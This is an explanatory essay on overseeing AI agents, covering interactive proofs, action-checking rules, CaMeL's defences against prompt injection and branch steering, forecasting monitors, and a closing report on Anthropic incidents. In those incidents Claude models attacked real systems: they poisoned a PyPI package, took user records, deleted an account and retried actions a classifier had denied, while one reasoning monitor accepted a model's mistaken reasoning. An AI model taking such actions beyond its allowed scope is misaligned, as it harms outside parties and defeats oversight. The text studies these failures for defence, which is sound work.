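An overseer needs similar evidence before it can trust an AI agent in this way. Greater skill makes the agent more likely to reach its target, whether the target is good or bad. Chess also has a definite result that anyone can check, but an agent told to improve customer satisfaction might reach a target that only resembles what its users meant.

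According to Arbital, a superior agent may be predictable in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best play. For example, no program's skill at noughts and crosses can surprise a competent player. Restricting an agent to a few well-understood actions can therefore make it easier to predict, however capable it is elsewhere.

### Proofs that hold against every prover

An overseer can sometimes check an agent's claim without trusting the agent or predicting anything about it. If an agent reports that 8,051 equals 83 times 97, the overseer only has to multiply. *Interactive proofs*, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, extend this idea to claims that have no such simple check. A powerful prover answers questions from a weaker verifier, which can toss coins. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

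- *Completeness.* If the claim is true, a capable prover that follows the protocol can convince the verifier.
- *Soundness.* If the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability.

Suppose an agent claims that diagrams A and B show different computer networks, not the same network with its computers renamed. In each round, the overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose a diagram, renames its computers at random and sends the renamed diagram to the agent. The agent must say which diagram the overseer chose.

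Suppose diagram A connects four computers in a line, 1–2–3–4. If diagram B is a star, with computer 1 connected to each of the others, the claim is true. The agent can always answer correctly by checking whether any computer has three connections.

If diagram B is the line 2–4–1–3, the claim is false. There are 12 ways to arrange four named computers in a line, and after the renaming each is equally likely, whichever diagram the overseer chose. The agent's picture therefore contains no information about the coin toss, and any answer is right with probability 1/2. With a new coin toss and renaming in every round, a false claim passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty.

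This bound holds even if the agent has unlimited computing power and knows the whole protocol, as long as the coin tosses stay secret until the agent answers. The overseer needs no model of the agent. If there were thousands of computers to rename, the overseer couldn't try every possible renaming, but it would still only have to toss coins, shuffle names and compare answers.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that efficient verifiers can use interactive proofs for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking an agent can be intractable even in a fixed, finite environment, because the problem can be as hard as any in PSPACE. That limits an overseer working alone. Shamir's result means that, for problems within PSPACE, a powerful prover could do the work and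 convince the overseer of the answer, although the work might take even the prover far too long.

The protocol needs an exact claim, such as "this program never writes outside its folder", rather than a vague one like "this plan is good for the company". A proof covers only that claim, so an agent that has proved it may still be wrong or dishonest about other things.

### When the overseer and the agent predict each other

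A capable agent may also model its overseer. They can't each store a complete copy of the other's memory plus anything else, because each would then need more memory than the other. They could store copies of each other's programs, but if each had to simulate the other's decision before making its own, neither would ever decide.

Prediction can fail even without this regress, because an agent that learns a forecast before acting can make it false, as the three-state source could defeat the blind overseer. An overseer avoids both problems if it judges each action after the agent proposes it.

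An overseer that has to choose first can choose at random. Suppose it can audit only one of two accounts each month, and one of them contains an error. If it decides by tossing a fair coin, it audits the right account half the time, however well anyone models the overseer. If a new error appears every month, the chance of missing all ten errors in ten months is 1 in 1,024. As in the network protocol, the guarantee comes from the secret coin toss, so it doesn't require a better model of the other side.

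Gumbau Mezquita describes another regress, in which every overseer needs its own overseer. An overseer able to verify everything about a general agent would itself have to be a general agent, and would be just as hard to verify. The theorem assumes that each overseer can run any program and modifies itself. The two-state monitor does neither, and people can inspect it completely.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that weaker overseers have blind spots. For any verifier that tests a finite set of inputs, some system behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a good reason not to certify an agent from tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that checks every relevant action as it happens, since the monitor sees the inputs that actually occur. A chain of overseers can therefore end with a simple one if people can state its rule precisely and it can enforce that rule. Nobody has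 such a rule for "act in the user's interest", so the regress remains a problem for overseers with goals that broad.

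## Safety layers for AI agents in practice

People have already built many safety layers for jobs narrower than acting in the user's interest. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have tested several kinds on language-model agents. The simplest contain no model of how the agent behaves or how its environment changes.

### Rules that check each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing rules that an agent must follow. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the agent's language model reconsider. Like Schneider's security automata, AgentSpec can check a rule just before the agent acts.

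Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that runs code by giving it 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw that the request asked for.

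In another test, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without rules, and none with them. The rules lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which blocked 96 risky scenarios, stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops. The rule uses knowledge of the environment and needs no information about why the robot is about to pour. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while an agent's run took 10 to 25 seconds.

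These results are probably better than users should expect, because the researchers wrote the rules for the same kinds of risk they tested. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some of these rules protected only the files named in the examples. Another banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

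### Restricting what untrusted text can change

Agents that read emails and web pages are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text and the agent follows them. Google DeepMind's CaMeL limits what such instructions can do. Its design, explained by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues in *CaMeLoT* (2026), uses two language models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text but can't use tools. A separate interpreter runs the plan.

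For example, a plan to invite Bob to a meeting could have three steps:

1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the plan already exists, but may still be able to pass off another address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it, and a policy checks these labels before each tool runs. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the attack. It would also stop the plan when nobody had tampered with the channel, much as Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a secret file stops harmless reports.

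*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box. CaMeL therefore doesn't depend on predicting how the model will respond to an attack. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks, while the agent completes a comparable share of its tasks.

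CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan starts. It translates the plan into a finite-state machine and uses a standard verification program to test every path through it. One of its rules for a security team is that the agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. A monitor that can only halt an agent can't enforce this rule, but CaMeLoT can reject a plan if some path leaves a ticket open. Because the interpreter allows only the steps in the plan, the plan is an exact model of which steps the agent might take, and the overseer can use it without understanding the language model.

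Checking the plan in advance also avoids starting a run that would fail near the end. When a plan breaks a rule, the verifier returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model can use that path to write a better plan. However, the translation allows loops to repeat any number of times, including numbers that could never occur, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

Fixing the plan in advance is much harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the method kept at most 57% of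 leading models' performance but improved some smaller models by up to 19%.

In this design the planner needs a model of the environment, because it has to foresee what the screen might show. Foerster and colleagues also found that the design is still vulnerable to what they call *branch steering*. An attacker can draw a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent will click on it, following its own plan for closing banners. The labels that protect an email address do little here, because a click has no fixed meaning.

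### Classifying text

A content classifier reads an agent's inputs or outputs and labels them as acceptable or not. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe prompts and replies. Such a classifier doesn't need to predict anything about the agent or the world. It works best when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for building a bomb.

An agent's actions are often hard to judge from their text alone. The same command to click a point on the screen could log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is displayed there. A purchase may be harmless by itself and still leave too little money for the rent. A classifier needs information about what is on the screen to judge the click, and some forecast of the consequences to judge the purchase.

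### Learning how an agent usually behaves

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, forecasts from records of earlier runs. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method reduces each moment to three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination is a state, and the method counts how often one state follows another. The stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen 184 times, and 31 of those times the stove was on at the next step, which gives a probability of about 17%.

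The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. While the robot works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its present state onwards. If this is below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either halts the robot or adds a warning to its instructions. The ProbGuard researchers learned each chain from 30 runs of a task and obtained these averages:

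| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the robot | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents most harm by stopping the robot from doing most of its work. Warning the robot led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting it at a threshold of 0.5, so the response to a forecast can matter as much as the forecast.

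The researchers also tested ProbGuard on simulated self-driving software. With a threshold of 0.3, it gave a warning before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second ahead. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run.

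A forecast takes under 50 milliseconds for the robot and about 100 for the car. Guaranteeing the forecasts' accuracy would take far more data. The researchers calculate that they would need 530 to 100,000 runs of a household task, depending on the task, to keep the error in the probability below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The guarantee would also assume that the chosen facts include everything relevant about the past.

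ProbGuard's chain describes the agent and its environment together. The 17% reflects both the robot's habits and the tasks people give it, and the counts don't separate the two. A new version of the robot's language model could change the probabilities, but ProbGuard doesn't update the chain while it runs. In the stove example, an overseer that could switch off the stove remotely would not need the chain, because it could turn the stove off after nine minutes whatever the robot was likely to do next.

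### Predicting consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReGuard, a small language model that acts as a safety filter for AI agents. ReGuard reads a text description of the situation and estimates how close the system will come to failure if the agent takes its proposed action and then does its best to avoid failure. If failure would be unavoidable by this estimate, ReGuard substitutes an action of its own. The same kind of calculation finds a car's largest controlled-invariant set, but ReGuard learned it by trial and error in a simulator.

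In the main test, an agent steered a simulated car between obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. When ReGuard chose every action itself, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The success rate was 85.2% for a filter with access to the exact positions of the car and obstacles, and 31.7% for GPT-4o without special training. ReGuard rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best possible backup could have kept the car safe. But it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own backup could not recover, so it often overestimated that backup.

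The same filter worked with agents of three sizes without any information about how they chose their actions. It did need a model of the agent's surroundings, which sometimes include people. In another test, a second language model played a human driver, and ReGuard could only give advice, so it had to learn what kind of wording would make each driver turn the wheel. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary simulated driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who listened only to urgent-sounding advice.

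Few studies compare predictive and non-predictive layers on the same task. Pandya and colleagues did so by training a monitor in the style of Llama Guard on the driving task. It used the same small language model as ReGuard, but it learned only whether the next step would cause a failure. When it detected danger, it ended the run. It had the lowest failure rate of all the methods, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. They then gave this monitor a good backup controller, which hardly helped, because the alarm came too late for the car to steer away. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents.

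This result supports using prediction for a car, but it doesn't show that prediction is better for an agent that can stop without harm, because the non-predictive monitor failed least when ending the run counted as safe. In a shopping task where the agent had to get a basket below $50 before checkout, ReGuard and GPT-4o without any safety training each succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets.

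Other comparisons are less informative. The ProbGuard paper reports that its system used 12% fewer tokens (pieces of text that a language model processes) than AgentSpec, but it doesn't compare the two on safety. Both systems were tested on household tasks from the same collection, but AgentSpec's completion rate is for a separate set of safe tasks. ProbGuard also gave earlier warnings than REDriver, another predictive monitor, in most of the driving scenarios, but without REDriver's false-alarm rate at the same settings, we can't tell which monitor is better.

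ReGuard requires a simulator in which failures do no harm, and no such simulator exists for most of what a general AI agent might do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a broader predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm, and block or replace the action if the probability exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. They expect stronger guarantees to also require limits on how developers design the agent.

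### Claude models on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

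Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its user records and deleted an account. After the exercise automatically shut down its target machine, an internal research model searched nearby addresses and broke into another organisation's system. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

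The designers thought the network was closed, but it was open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A barrier that blocks all connections to outside machines works without predicting what the model will try. A monitor could not have taken an equally clear rule from the prompts, because none of them listed which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The mistake about the agents is harder to describe. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of a simulation. This explanation implies that the models would have stopped if they had seen good evidence that the network was real. Anthropic tested this for the September assessment by replaying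 parts of the runs with altered evidence.

Mythos 5 noticed at one point that a website "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that the site was probably simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence alone judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. In replays from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, stronger evidence of a real network raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

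Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that it had permission to attack. Evidence that the company had existed for years only reduced the share of replays in which it continued to interact with the company's system from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The July explanation was more accurate for the research model, which always backed off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never did when the inserted statement was that it was simulated.

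An overseer that relied on the July explanation would therefore have expected Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 to stop when they saw evidence of a real network, and it would usually have been wrong. A corrected description might also soon be out of date. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, so a forecast based on the older model would be far off for the newer one.

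### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic also ran several of its monitors on the records of the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers look for content that could help someone attack a computer. The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, its programming tool, evaluates each action before it runs. A third monitor, itself a language model, reviews records afterwards, including the monitored model's written reasoning and its actions. A filter then rechecks what this monitor flags.

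| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Reasoning monitor, share of actions flagged | about 1% | about 50% | caught, but no rate given |

The cyber classifiers would have ended all three sessions, since one flagged turn is enough, but they would also have ended the exercise Anthropic intended. They started flagging at the instructions and flagged many turns before the models reached the internet. Anthropic switches them off for cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. They detect hacking, but the problem here was that the models hacked the wrong machines. The auto-mode classifier had the opposite problem with the research model. The classifier's instructions allow ordinary capture-the-flag work, and the attack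 looked like that.

The reasoning monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. In the research model's incident, the reasoning helped because the harm was hard to see from the actions alone. The monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not noticed the harm it was causing and written it down.

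A monitor could judge each action both with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if either judgement was bad, though this would cause more false alarms. An independent source of facts about the environment, such as a record of which addresses belong to the exercise, would improve it further. Anthropic has also built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after the incidents happened.

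The percentages come mostly from runs in which no monitor intervened, and blocking an action can change what an agent does next. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company after the auto-mode classifier denied an action. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier also denied. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue, so its designers did not have to predict which of these an agent would do.
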